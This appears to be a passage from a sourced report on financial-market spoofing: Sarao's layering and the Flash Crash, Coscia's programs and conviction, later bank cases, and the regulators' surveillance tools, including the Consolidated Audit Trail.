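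Sarao learned to trade after answering a newspaper advertisement in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*. He later set up his own company, as its only employee, and became a member of CME in May 2008. The government's court papers give the fullest account of what he did next. Trillium, Hold Brothers and Athena settled without admitting anything, but Sarao accepted the CFTC's allegations in November 2016. He did so as part of a deal, though his own e-mails support the main allegations.

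### A program built to avoid trading

Sarao began working with programmers in late 2008. On 26 January 2009 he told one of them that a prototype was running and that it now had to work "in terms of me moving the market like we discussed". A week later he wrote that when he had bet on a fall in prices, he wanted to "spoof [the market] down". By 27 February he was complaining that other traders kept filling his false orders, which cost him money. These e-mails appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016). They leave little doubt about his intent and suggest that he already had false orders in the market.

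In June 2009 he asked the company that made his trading software for changes that would prevent accidental trades. One was a function he called "cancel if close", which would withdraw an order when the market approached it. According to the CFTC, he also wanted the software to:

- let him choose how close the market could come before an order disappeared;
- enter several orders at different prices with one click;
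- cancel an order if too few other orders stood ahead of it; and
- cancel the rest of an order as soon as any part of it traded.

The last of these functions would cancel the other 498 contracts in an order for 500 if someone bought 2. A trader who really wanted to sell 500 contracts would have little use for that. Sarao had also described "cancel if close" to his broker when he asked for help finding a technician, so the broker had a written clue to his plans nine months before it looked into his cancellations.

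In November Sarao wrote that the version he had received placed sell orders three, four, five and six ticks above the best ask whenever he turned it on. He asked for the code so he could create new versions himself.

Sarao started and stopped the program with a mouse click. On average, it moved his orders within half a second of a price change. The court counted 3,653 uses of the program and 19,888 layered orders, only 90 of which were even partly filled.

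Sarao also placed some false orders by hand, including orders for 2,000 contracts, the largest size CME allowed according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016). In 2012 and 2013 he also used a program that kept his false orders at the back of the queue at each price. CME fills the earliest orders at each price first, and an order that grows moves to the back. When another trader joined the queue, the program added one contract to Sarao's false order so that the new arrival would trade first.

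### The trading of 4 May 2010

Two days before the crash, Sarao had the fifth-highest trading volume in the E-mini. At 12:00:36 p.m. New York time, the best ask was 1,172.50. His program placed four sell orders for 600 contracts each, at 1,173.25, 1,173.50, 1,173.75 and 1,174.00, all within two thousandths of a second.

The four orders had a face value of more than $140 million. As in the invented layering cycle, the lowest was three ticks above the best ask, and the program moved all four with the market. It changed each order 152 times in twelve minutes, about once every five seconds. Sarao then cancelled all four without selling any contracts through them.

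He ran the program 31 times that day, for three hours and twenty minutes in total. While it was on, he typically sold contracts and bought them back slightly cheaper. After he turned it off and the price recovered, he typically bought contracts and sold them at a slightly higher price. Over the day he bought 65,015 contracts, sold the same number and made $876,823 after fees. That is about $13.50 for each contract bought and sold, or slightly more than one tick.

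Some of this may have been ordinary trading profit, because the figure covers all his E-mini trades that day. From 2010 to 2014 he made about $40 million in the E-mini, and the authorities attributed $12.9 million of his profits to false orders.

### Questions and warnings

CME's first recorded contact with Sarao, in March 2009, was about orders he was entering and cancelling before trading opened, not about the layering program. During this pre-opening period, CME accepts orders without filling them and publishes an indicative opening price, which it thought Sarao's activity was significantly affecting. *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Gregory LaBerta (2015), dates the practice from September 2008 to October 2009, so Sarao continued it for about seven months after CME raised it with him.

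On 23 March 2010, CME told Sarao's broker that Sarao had just received 1,613 rejection messages in five minutes, each for an order that was "not in the book". LaBerta believed that other traders had tried to fill orders Sarao had already cancelled. A member of the broker's compliance department looked into it, saw that Sarao was using an automated program and noted that he seemed to be deleting "a huge amount of orders a second".

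Another employee of the broker told Sarao this was not allowed. On 31 March he apologised and claimed he had only been showing a friend what "the high frequency geeks" did almost 24 hours a day. Nothing in LaBerta's account suggests that the broker then restricted his trading. On 27 April he used the layering program 60 times and made $821,389.

CME followed up on Sarao's pre-opening orders in a letter dated 6 May 2010, fourteen months after first contacting him, and reminded him that such orders had to be genuine. The crash happened to occur the same day, and his layering program ran for more than four hours. CME sent a copy of the letter to his broker, which suggested that he call its compliance department with any questions. On 25 May he replied that he had called CME instead "and told em to kiss my ass".

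On 7 July, the German futures exchange Eurex, where Sarao also traded, asked him through a broker whether he entered and deleted his orders automatically or by hand. Sarao answered that he did so "manually by me and only me" and that his orders were "100% at risk, 100% of the time". The CFTC lists only one broker for his E-mini trading at the time. If he used the same firm for Eurex, its compliance staff had seen evidence of automation in his CME trading less than four months earlier.

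The next dated inquiry came almost four years later. In the meantime Sarao changed brokers three times and made $4.1 million on 4 August 2011 alone. The broker he used from 2012 recorded which program had sent each order. More than 99% of his layered orders came from the automated program, which he rarely used for anything else. The broker could therefore have used its own records to tell nearly all of these false orders apart from his other trading.

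By May 2014, at the CFTC's request, the Financial Conduct Authority, which had replaced the FSA as the UK's market regulator, had sent Sarao a questionnaire. In his reply of 29 May, he described himself as an "old school point and click prop trader", meaning that he traded his own money by hand. He admitted placing orders that moved with the market, but said he did so rarely. He also wrote that he had paid a software company for a program to disguise his orders, which he said he needed because other traders were trying to exploit them.

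LaBerta signed the criminal complaint on 11 February 2015, and it remained secret for ten weeks. The CFTC filed a sealed lawsuit on 17 April and had Sarao's assets frozen the same day. The CFTC (2015) announced its case on 21 April, the day of the arrest. It alleged that Sarao had continued to place orders he did not intend to have filled and had traded as recently as 6 April.

### The length of the delay

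The length of the delay depends on where one starts counting.

| Starting date | What happened | Time to the arrest |
|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | Sarao places the earliest of the suspicious orders before the opening | About 6 years 7 months |
| January 2009 | The fraud he later admitted begins | 6 years 3 months |
| March 2009 | CME contacts him about the orders before the opening | About 6 years 1 month |
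| June 2009 | He asks for "cancel if close" | 5 years 10 months |
| 23 March 2010 | CME alerts his broker to the rejection messages | 5 years 1 month |
| 6 May 2010 | The Flash Crash | 4 years 11 months |

The best estimate is that Sarao began spoofing in January 2009. He admitted to that date, and in February he complained about losing money on his "spoofs", which implies that he was already placing them. Both legal complaints filed in 2015 gave June 2009 as the start, probably because the authorities had not yet found the earlier e-mails or could not yet rely on them. The orders he placed before the market opened may also have been manipulative, but the charges did not cover them.

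Recognition came no later than 11 February 2015, when LaBerta swore that there was probable cause to charge Sarao, so the detection lag was at most six years and one month. If CME's contact in March 2009 counts as the first flag, the lag was at least two months and the response gap was about six years. If only a sign of the layering program counts, the first flag was the alert of 23 March 2010, the minimum lag was almost fifteen months, and the response gap was five years and one month.

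In March 2010, the broker's staff told Sarao that mass cancellation was not allowed, and they could presumably have closed his account. That warning could count as recognition, but in the quoted e-mails they treated the cancellations as a breach of rules or a technical problem and did not accuse him of misleading anyone.

Sarao used the layering program 3,653 times, all or nearly all of them after that alert. Closing the account could have prevented many of those uses, although he might have found another broker, as Swift Trade did.

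The date of the charge may have depended more on a legal deadline than on the pace of the investigation. According to getAbstract's summary of a book by the journalist Liam Vaughan, the CFTC had to bring charges within five years of the crash. It filed its lawsuit nineteen days before that deadline.

### Why nobody ran a simple screen

Sarao's orders were easy to pick out once someone compared them with everyone else's. On the twelve days the CFTC examined closely, his layered orders averaged 504 contracts, while other traders' orders averaged 7. He cancelled nearly all of his layered orders, which was about twice the usual cancellation rate for orders of that size.

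The difference is even greater when counting the contracts in every changed order, with an order counted again each time it changed. On 4 May 2010 Sarao's total was 7.4 million, or 42% of the market total. On 6 May it was more than 20 million, while all other traders combined had fewer than 19 million. About 15,000 traders were active in the E-mini that day, according to *Flash Crash* (Vaughan, 2020).

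An analyst could have found him by calculating this total for each trader and sorting the list. CME's records included a trader code for every order, and Themis Trading argued after the arrest that the authorities had only needed to check it. Four days after the crash, CME reported "no evidence" of "any undue concentration of activity" among its traders, as Bloomberg noted in 2015. CME may have been thinking of completed trades, but Sarao had made more changes to orders than the rest of the market combined.

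CME's records could also have disproved Sarao's claim that he traded by hand, because no one can enter four orders in two thousandths of a second with a mouse. The inquiries relied on answers from Sarao, who had good reason to lie.

The CFTC's chairman, Timothy Massad, attributed the delay to the markets' size and complexity, according to Gulf News' *Delayed flash crash arrest may herald future spoofing detection woes*. Those factors may explain why nobody noticed the orders by eye, but a computer can easily rank 15,000 traders.

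David Wilderhorn, whose company made surveillance software, suggested that technology firms in 2009 might not have realized that layering could be illegal. This explanation is more convincing for the early years, since the US ban on spoofing took effect only in July 2011. But the London Stock Exchange had been searching for layering since 2008, and Sarao continued for almost three years after the ban.

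The CFTC was poorly placed to run such a screen itself. Bloomberg reported that the agency still did not monitor all futures trading in 2015. The Justice Department relied on outside consultants to analyse Sarao's orders. That left the screening to CME, which earned fees from his trading. James Koutoulas, the head of an investment firm, called the exchange "massively conflicted" about policing high-volume traders. There is no direct evidence that fees influenced how CME handled Sarao, and it did question him. But it seems never to have put its separate concerns together and examined his orders as a whole.

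A cruder screen based only on cancellations might not have worked, because it would have flagged many innocent firms. A useful screen would have looked for very large orders that changed dozens of times and never traded. CME also received many accusations to check. Business Insider's *The trader blamed for the 'flash crash' tried to blow the whistle* reports that Sarao himself made more than 100 complaints about other traders.

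In February 2009, Sarao asked his programmer to make it easy to vary the size of his orders, because he worried that other people would notice if he kept using the same size.

### The outside trader's tip

An anonymous trader appears to have started the investigation that led to the charges. According to getAbstract, he worked in Chicago and was testing a new system on data from the day of the crash. He noticed large blocks of sell orders that stayed above the best ask, moved with the market and did not trade. The crash may have helped expose Sarao by giving outsiders a reason to study that day's orders.

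An outsider could see the pattern in the public data but not who was responsible. Mathematical Investor noted that academics who had studied how order imbalances contributed to the crash had the same problem.

The trader's lawyers, Hagens Berman, said that he had spent hundreds of hours on his analysis and that his complaint had prompted the case. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in giving its client the credit. But a lawyer familiar with the CFTC's thinking also told Gulf News that the agency could not have been investigating continuously for five years, and that something must have revived the matter.

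Hagens Berman did not say when its client contacted the CFTC. The tip most likely came between July 2010, when Congress created the whistleblower programme he used, and May 2014, by which time the CFTC was asking about Sarao. If so, the authorities took between eleven months and four years nine months to act on it publicly.

### Plea and sentence

Sarao spent four months in a British prison in 2015 before his release on bail. A US grand jury indicted him on 22 counts that September, and Britain extradited him on 7 November 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. Two days later he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. The spoofing count concerned five orders from 10 March 2014. The ban on spoofing was not yet in force at the time of the crash, so prosecutors charged his 2010 trading as fraud and price manipulation.

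Sarao agreed to give up the $12.9 million he had gained from false orders. The civil settlement added a $25.7 million penalty and a permanent trading ban. He had little left to pay with because, according to his lawyers, he had lost about $70 million to dishonest investment promoters.

Sarao faced 78 to 97 months in prison under the sentencing guidelines, the South China Morning Post reported. After his plea, he helped the authorities build cases against other traders. Investigators had access to all the trading data they needed, but he had to teach them what to look for. He showed them videos he had made of his own trading and explained how to recognize false orders. According to Bloomberg, the government used what he told them to reprogram its detection software.

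Prosecutors cited his help and his autism when they recommended that he serve no more time in prison. On 28 January 2020 Judge Virginia Kendall sentenced him to the four months he had already served and a year of home confinement, according to Dechert, the law firm that defended him.

### His part in the crash

US regulators first alleged that manipulation played a role in the Flash Crash when they charged Sarao, Fortune (2015) reported. They argued that his orders contributed to an imbalance between offers and bids, which in turn contributed to the crash, but they did not claim that he caused it alone. When he settled with the CFTC, Sarao accepted that he had contributed to the imbalance. In his guilty plea, he admitted to extensive layering on the day of the crash, but the agreed facts do not include any effect on the crash.

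His orders were large enough to matter. On 6 May he ran the layering program continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. New York time, whereas he usually ran it for about seven minutes at a time. It kept 3,000 contracts on offer, and later 3,600, which made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book. By the end, his layered orders almost equalled all the bids in the market. Between 1:33 and 2:45 p.m. he also placed 135 other sell orders totalling 32,046 contracts, and cancelled 132 of those orders before they traded. The E-mini fell by 3.61% while the program was running.

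In a study drafted in January 2016, the economist Eric Aldrich, the legal scholar Joseph Grundfest and the astronomer Gregory Laughlin concluded that unsettled markets and the size and method of Waddell & Reed's sale were enough to explain the crash without Sarao's orders. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* quotes their finding that the excess of sell orders grew substantially in the hour before the crash, but only "deep in the book", well away from the best ask.

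Sarao placed his layered orders several ticks from the best ask, so this finding is compatible with the government's account of what he did. The disagreement is about how much such orders affect prices. The government's expert found that the E-mini typically fell while Sarao's program was on and recovered when he turned it off. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois put the average drop at a little more than one tick. The 3.61% fall on 6 May was about 165 ticks. Even if his orders had ten times their usual effect in that day's volatile market, they would account for less than a tenth of the fall.

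The timing also weakens the government's case. Sarao cancelled his layered orders at 2:40:12 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. The government said that prices usually recovered when he cancelled such orders. But his other false orders continued for a few more minutes, and buyers he had already frightened away might not have come back at once.

Layering on this scale did not normally cause a crash. Sarao's program ran for four hours and 25 minutes on 6 May, the day of the crash. It ran for four hours and 14 minutes the day before and four hours and 35 minutes on 28 January 2011, without a comparable crash on either day. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin's conclusion does not rule out a smaller role for Sarao. He may have made the crash worse even if it could have happened without him. The evidence is most consistent with a modest contribution, although nobody has reliably measured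 its size.

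## Spoofing cases after the 2010 ban, 2011 to 2020

The United States made spoofing in futures a specific offence while Sarao was still layering. Michael Coscia, a New Jersey trader, was the first person convicted under the ban. His programs ran for ten weeks in 2011 before an exchange raised concerns. Traders at JPMorgan and Scotiabank spoofed for more than eight years, mainly by hand.

### What the ban changed

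The ban on spoofing was part of the Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed on 21 July 2010, as Law360 noted. It took effect on 16 July 2011, according to the Department of Justice. Because the ban covered any order placed with the intent to cancel, the CFTC no longer had to prove that an artificial price existed or that the trader had caused it.

A trader can therefore break the law without making any money. In September 2018 Mizuho Bank agreed to pay $250,000 over false orders that its trader had placed to see how the market would react. Mark notes that this was the first spoofing case in which the CFTC did not allege that the trader had placed any genuine orders to benefit from the false ones. A computer search for false orders followed by a trade on the other side would have missed this conduct.

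Congress barely explained what it meant by spoofing. The CFTC began work on a detailed rule in November 2010 but abandoned it, largely because it could not define the offence clearly. It issued guidance in May 2013, almost two years after the ban took effect. Reed Smith's *CFTC Update* (2013) explained that, under this guidance, spoofing requires intent to cancel the order but not intent to manipulate the market.

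Intent to cancel an order before it trades remained the hardest part of spoofing to prove. Coscia's lawyers argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and that nothing tangible separated his intentions from theirs. In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), Judge Ripple wrote for the appeal court that lawful traders cancel when some later condition is met, whereas a spoofer never wants the order to trade. Prosecutors may prove this intent from circumstantial evidence, and Coscia's programs supplied a great deal of it.

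### Coscia's two programs

Coscia had about 25 years' experience when he hired a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to write two programs called Flash Trader and Quote Trader. Coscia began using them on CME Group's exchanges on 8 August 2011, 23 days after the ban took effect. By 6 September he was also using them on the London futures market of the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE).

The table is based on a timed example from Brent crude oil futures that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in its *Final Notice* (2013). Each contract covers 1,000 barrels. At the start, the best bid was $115.86 a barrel and the best ask was $115.88.

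| Milliseconds from start | What the program did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Bid for 17 contracts at $115.86 |
| 23 to 231 | Placed false sell orders for 122, 85 and 54 contracts, at $115.89, $115.88 and $115.87 |
| 232 to 234 | Bought the 17 contracts at $115.86 |
| 257 to 265 | Cancelled the three sell orders |
| 294 | Offered 17 contracts at $115.88 |
| 316 to 550 | Placed false buy orders for 99, 88 and 122 contracts, at $115.82, $115.83 and $115.86 |
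| 579 | Sold the 17 contracts at $115.88 |
| 593 to 609 | Cancelled the three buy orders |

Coscia made two cents a barrel on 17,000 barrels, or $340, in about six-tenths of a second. He often repeated the cycle hundreds of times a day.

Sarao kept his false orders several ticks away from the market so that nobody would fill them. Coscia placed his much closer, where they had more effect, and relied on speed to cancel them before they were filled. Only 0.57% of his large orders lasted longer than a second, compared with 65% of the large orders of other high-frequency traders. He placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million on CME Group's exchanges, plus about $280,000 on ICE.

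The main victims were other firms that used trading programs. One, Teza Technologies, lost $10,000 in an hour because its program sold or bought each time a very large order appeared on the other side. At least one significant firm stopped trading on ICE because of him.

### How ICE found the pattern

Alexander Gerko testified at Coscia's trial that very large orders kept appearing on one side of the market and then switching to the other. He had been a portfolio manager at GSA Capital, the firm that had complained about Swift Trade in 2007. The firm noticed the orders because it was losing a substantial amount of money. The court rulings and settlements do not record whether or when it or anyone else complained to an exchange.

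ICE identified the pattern with a surveillance tool that generated an alert when a trader filled a small order and then cancelled large orders on the opposite side. For September and October 2011, according to Ripple (2021) in *United States of America v. Michael Coscia*, the tool produced 14,141 alerts for Coscia and 1,328 for all other traders combined, so Coscia accounted for 91% of the total.

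A simple count of cancellations would not have singled out Coscia. He cancelled 47,649 orders in Brent futures in that period, less than 0.1% of the market's roughly 71.8 million cancellations. He stood out only when the search included the sequence of events and the size of the orders.

Comparing how often large and small orders traded would also have been a poor test by itself. On CME Group's exchanges, more than a third of Coscia's small orders traded, compared with fewer than one in a thousand of his large ones. After his conviction, he found 1,189 traders with a bigger gap between the two rates in at least one market. The judges rejected the comparison because his own figures combined 17 markets. It did not clear him, but an investigator relying on the gap alone could still have had more than a thousand traders to check.

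The FCA reported that Coscia stopped using the programs when ICE told him of its concerns. The FCA, the CFTC and CME Group all gave 18 October 2011 as the last day of the misconduct, so ICE had presumably contacted him by then. The response gap would therefore be ten weeks or less. The detection lag is less certain because ICE did not publish when it concluded that he had broken its rules, but it was at most 23 months, since the FCA issued its findings on 3 July 2013.

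### The fines of 2013

Three authorities punished Coscia in July 2013, and he settled with all of them. The CFTC's order, *In the Matter of Panther Energy Trading LLC and Michael J. Coscia*, required him and his company to give up $1.4 million in profits, pay a penalty of the same amount and stop trading for a year. It was the CFTC's first penalty under the new ban. The FCA fined him $903,176. CME Group fined him $200,000 and barred him for six months (*Notice of Disciplinary Action*, 2013).

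He and his company therefore had to pay about $3.9 million, more than twice what he had made. Even so, one CFTC commissioner called the spoofing an "egregious violation" that warranted a much longer ban than the one year imposed (Chilton, 2013, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton*).

CME Group's disciplinary panel inferred Coscia's intent from his trading alone. It considered the difference in size between his orders on the two sides of the market, the share of large orders he cancelled and how briefly they lasted. But Coscia had neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules, and the panel did not have to convince a jury.

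### The programmer's evidence

A grand jury indicted Coscia on 1 October 2014. On 3 November 2015, after a seven-day trial, a jury convicted him on all six counts of spoofing and all six of commodities fraud, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017). The judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

Park, the programmer, was the witness who could explain what Coscia had wanted. He testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy" and be "used to pump [the] market". Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted other traders' algorithms to react. He had designed the large orders to avoid being filled, and the program cancelled them in any of three situations:

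- a set time had passed, usually measured in milliseconds;
- someone had filled part of a large order; or
- the small order on the other side had traded in full.

The second condition is especially hard to explain innocently. A trader who wants to sell 122 contracts should be pleased to sell the first 10, but Coscia's program would then cancel the other 112. It had no such rule for the small orders. When CFTC lawyers asked him about the difference before the trial, Coscia replied, "That's just how it was programmed." At the trial he said there was "less risk" in doing it that way.

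Coscia argued in his defence that all his orders were real because anyone could trade against them while they were in the market. He also testified that he did not mind whether his large or small orders traded. Hank Bessembinder, a financial markets expert called by the government, replied that an indifferent trader's results should be far more even. Coscia had traded more than ten times as many contracts through his small orders as through his large orders.

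The appeal court accepted that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but found the combined evidence easily sufficient. The program was especially important evidence because Coscia had set the conditions for cancelling orders before he placed any, so he could not plausibly claim to have changed his mind 450,000 times. This argument works only if a person chose the tactic, so it does not apply to programs that learn to manipulate by themselves.

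Prosecutors had more difficulty with Andre Flotron, a former precious metals trader at the Swiss bank UBS and the second person to stand trial in a criminal spoofing case. They accused him of spoofing by hand for five years and of training a junior colleague to do it, according to *Anti-Spoofing Enforcement 2018 Year in Review* (2019). He allegedly placed his genuine orders as "iceberg" orders, which hid most of their size from other traders, and left the false orders fully visible.

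At Flotron's trial, prosecutors had no program to show the jury. According to K&L Gates, they relied partly on his former colleagues, and a defence expert testified that one of them, Chan, had cancelled large orders twice as often as Flotron. The jury acquitted Flotron in April 2018. A trader who works by hand may have the same intent as Coscia, but investigators need messages or a convincing witness to prove it.

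### Why this case moved faster

The new ban helps explain why the CFTC could charge Coscia less than two years after he began, since the agency did not have to prove an artificial price. But the ban cannot explain how quickly ICE stopped him, because ICE acted under a general rule against disorderly trading. CME Group also used broadly worded rules. Law360 noted that it did not issue its own rule against spoofing until 29 August 2014.

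The search tool probably made more difference. The London Stock Exchange built its layering search only after Penson cut off Swift Trade, whereas ICE used its tool during the investigation of Coscia. His programs were also unusually easy to identify because they repeated nearly the same sequence thousands of times, and his average Brent order was for 40 contracts when the market average was two.

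Coscia's response to ICE was at least as important. He stopped using the programs and admitted what they did, whereas Swift Trade had moved to a new broker, and Sarao had lied about using automation and continued for years. ICE might have needed much longer to stop Coscia if he had responded as either of them did.

UK regulators had also warned traders against layering, in guidance issued in 2009 and by publishing the £8 million Swift Trade penalty on 31 August 2011. The misconduct the FCA identified on ICE began six days later. The FCA treated Coscia's failure to heed these warnings as making his offence worse.

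International cooperation went smoothly too. The FCA's newsletter *Market Watch* (2013) describes how the regulator worked with the CFTC and CME Group so that each could act in its own jurisdiction. The authorities prevented further harm quickly, but Coscia's criminal conviction came four years after the trading had stopped, about as long as other regulators had taken to punish Trillium or Hold Brothers.

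### Five later cases

Mark found that most of the spoofing prosecuted by 2019 was automated. But in the five cases below, people placed most of the false orders themselves, sometimes with the help of software. Coscia is included for comparison.

| Case | How traders placed orders | Onset | First flag | Recognition | Stop | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia | By program | 8 August 2011 | By 18 October 2011 | By 3 July 2013 | About 18 October 2011 | July 2013 |
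| Oystacher and 3Red | By hand, with automatic cancellation | December 2011 or earlier | Unknown | By November 2014 | Unknown (alleged spoofing lasted until January 2014) | November 2014 |
| Avalon and Lek | Mainly by hand | December 2010 | By 2013 | By March 2017 | Unknown (layering lasted until at least September 2016) | March 2017 |
| Tower | Mainly by hand | March 2012 | Unknown | By January 2018 | Unknown (spoofing lasted until at least December 2013) | January 2018 |
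| Scotiabank | Mainly by hand | January 2008 | Before July 2016 | By September 2018 | Unknown (spoofing lasted until July 2016) | September 2018 |
| JPMorgan | Mainly by hand | 2007 | Before the end of 2016 | By November 2018 | Unknown (spoofing lasted until 2016) | November 2018 |

Igor Oystacher, a Chicago trader, entered orders with a mouse. The CFTC alleged that he and his firm, 3Red, placed large false orders in oil, gas, copper and share-index futures, then suddenly traded in the opposite direction. He used a common software function that prevents traders from trading with themselves, so entering an order on the other side at the same price automatically cancelled his earlier orders. Other traders who had placed orders alongside his then traded with him. CME Group fined him in November 2014. The CFTC sued in October 2015, and the case ended in December 2016 with a $2.5 million penalty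 and a monitor for his trading.

**Avalon and Lek.** Avalon was a Ukrainian trading firm whose many traders layered orders for US shares through a New York broker, Lek Securities. As at Hold Brothers, the two firms were secretly connected: a man who worked for Lek had a hidden stake in Avalon. Exchanges and FINRA questioned Lek about the trading, and Lek introduced a control to block layering. According to the SEC, Lek relaxed the control after Avalon complained. Lek could have stopped the trading, but it was earning commissions from it. Regulators had suspected the trading for years by the time the SEC sued in March 2017. Lek settled, and a jury found against Avalon in November 2019.

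Three traders at Tower Research Capital, a New York firm best known for automated trading, spoofed share-index futures. Their software split false orders into smaller ones of random sizes, which addressed the worry Sarao had expressed to his programmer in 2009. The CFTC sued one trader in January 2018 over more than 36,000 false orders. Prosecutors charged all three that October, and two agreed to plead guilty. Tower settled in November 2019 for $67.4 million, then a record for spoofing, as Mark notes. The CFTC put other traders' losses at $32.6 million.

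The two bank cases lasted longest. They also show how little an early warning achieves when nobody acts on it.

### Warnings inside Scotiabank and JPMorgan

Four Scotiabank traders spoofed gold and other precious metals futures from January 2008 to July 2016. The bank admitted in its August 2020 settlement with the Justice Department that three of its compliance officers had substantial information about one trader's unlawful orders but did not prevent further misconduct. The officers were much better placed to act than an outside trader who saw only anonymous orders, because they knew who the trader was and their job was to raise such problems within the bank.

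This counts as recognition only if the officers understood that the orders were deceptive. A compliance officer can have all the relevant facts and still treat them as a technical matter, as Sarao's broker apparently did in 2010. If the officers did understand, the detection lag was shorter than the table shows, and much of the delay was a failure to respond. Faster surveillance would not have helped in that case, because people with authority already had the information.

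The CFTC first settled with Scotiabank in September 2018, for $800,000, and gave the bank credit for reporting its own spoofing. It later found that the bank had made false statements about the extent of the misconduct, and in August 2020 it ordered the bank to pay a further $127.4 million. A study that relied only on the 2018 settlement would have greatly understated the misconduct and dated its onset to 2013, more than five years too late.

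JPMorgan's traders placed hundreds of thousands of false orders in precious metals and US government bond futures. One of them pleaded guilty in August 2019 to spoofing thousands of times between 2007 and 2016, according to Mark. The CFTC's order of September 2020 dated the bank's misconduct from 2008 and listed several kinds of warning that the bank had received while it continued:

- alerts from its own surveillance system;
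- inquiries from CME Group and the CFTC; and
- an allegation of misconduct by one of its own traders.

The bank did not investigate these warnings adequately or stop the spoofing. The CFTC also found that some of the bank's early answers had misled the agency's investigators. As in Sarao's case, the authorities had relied on answers from the party under suspicion.

The warnings at JPMorgan came from different sources, including a trader who presumably understood the business. Someone who compared them should have had reason to examine the order records closely. Their importance is easier to see in hindsight, however, because a large bank receives many alerts about innocent trading and often has a legitimate reason to place large orders for clients.

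JPMorgan's $920 million settlement made up most of the Justice Department's spoofing penalties from companies in 2020. Rahman Ravelli's *Spoofing Market Manipulation 2020 Year in Review* put the total at more than $981 million.

Prosecutors could charge such old conduct partly because they treated spoofing as fraud, which can have a longer time limit. Three former JPMorgan traders challenged this approach on appeal, arguing that their orders had not misrepresented an "essential element of the bargain". The court rejected the argument in August 2025, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*.

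Manual spoofing may be harder to detect than automated spoofing, because people vary their timing and place fewer orders, and a bank's false orders are mixed with ordinary business. Coscia's automated spoofing lasted ten weeks and the banks' manual spoofing lasted eight years, but this is limited evidence, since Sarao used a program for more than five years. The cases also differ in how willing the wrongdoers were to stop and in whether anyone followed up the first suspicion.

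### The CFTC begins to search for itself

In a 2014 review, the CFTC recommended that two of CME Group's exchanges develop better methods of identifying spoofing and finish investigations faster. By then the ban had been in force for three years, and Sarao had only recently stopped using his layering program. CME Group had built a case against Coscia, but that does not show that it was searching systematically for other spoofers. The case's file number suggests that the investigation opened in 2011.

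The CFTC had also relied heavily on exchanges, brokers and outsiders to report cases. In January 2018 it announced a spoofing task force, and its enforcement staff increasingly analysed order data to find suspects themselves. They could compare a trader's cancelled orders with the same trader's trades on the other side of the market over several years, and so find cases that nobody had complained about.

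Enforcement increased sharply. In the year to September 2018, the CFTC brought 15 spoofing cases, according to Willkie's *To Spoof or Not to Spoof* (2019). By that point in 2018, CME Group had charged 44 market participants and ICE had brought seven charges. Several of the largest cases concerned orders that had been in exchange records since 2008, long before the CFTC had the methods to look for them, so the increase does not show that spoofing had become more common.

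## Market surveillance since 2010 and the cases that tested it

Since the Flash Crash, regulators in the United States and Europe have gained much fuller records of orders, and brokers have taken on new duties to check orders and report suspicious ones. Suspicious orders are now easier to find and trace to a customer. But the cases made public since 2024 show no clear fall in the time from the first known misconduct to a public charge. In those cases, it ranged from about two and a half years to about eleven.

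### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a single record of orders in US shares and share options, which would have saved its staff much of the work of collecting and matching data from separate exchanges and brokers. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how long the record took to build. In 2012 the agency adopted a rule requiring the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), and in 2016 it approved the industry's plan for it. Brokers began reporting in stages in 2020. The exchanges and FINRA, which had to build the system, told the SEC on 15 July 2024 that it was complete.

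Brokers and exchanges report each order's receipt, its routing from one firm to another, every change, and its cancellation or trade. The CAT's operator links these steps under one order number. A customer code connects orders that the same customer sends through different brokers.

A trader might place false sell orders on one exchange through one broker and buy on another exchange through a second broker. Each broker and each exchange would have only half the evidence. The CAT links both sets of orders to the same customer code, so an analyst can find them together. The code would also help an analyst follow a customer who changed brokers, as Swift Trade did in London. The SEC's older system for requesting data from brokers covers only completed trades, so it leaves out the cancellations an investigator needs to identify layering.

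The CAT has also helped expose front-running. In December 2022 the SEC charged two men over a $47 million scheme in which one traded just before or during large orders from the other's employer. Better Markets (2026), a campaign group that supports the CAT, quotes the SEC's announcement that its staff used the database to uncover the trading.

The CAT does not cover futures, so it would not have recorded Sarao's or Coscia's orders. Firms report to it by the next trading morning, which is too late to block an order. Since January 2026, the CAT has not had to collect customers' names, addresses or years of birth, because of privacy concerns. An analyst can still tell that two orders came from the same customer, but has to ask a broker who the customer is.

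The system has also cost far more than the SEC expected. The 2016 plan assumed about 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the CAT received 154 trillion records, or roughly 610 billion a trading day. The SEC had estimated running costs at $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. Savings brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million, still nearly three times the estimate.

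Brokers and exchanges have fought over who should pay for the CAT. An appeals court struck down the SEC's funding formula in July 2025 but left the CAT intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The SEC then approved a two-year replacement that splits the CAT charge for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, as FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes. A trade association and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged that formula too, and SIFMA, another industry group, asked to file a brief supporting them in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026).

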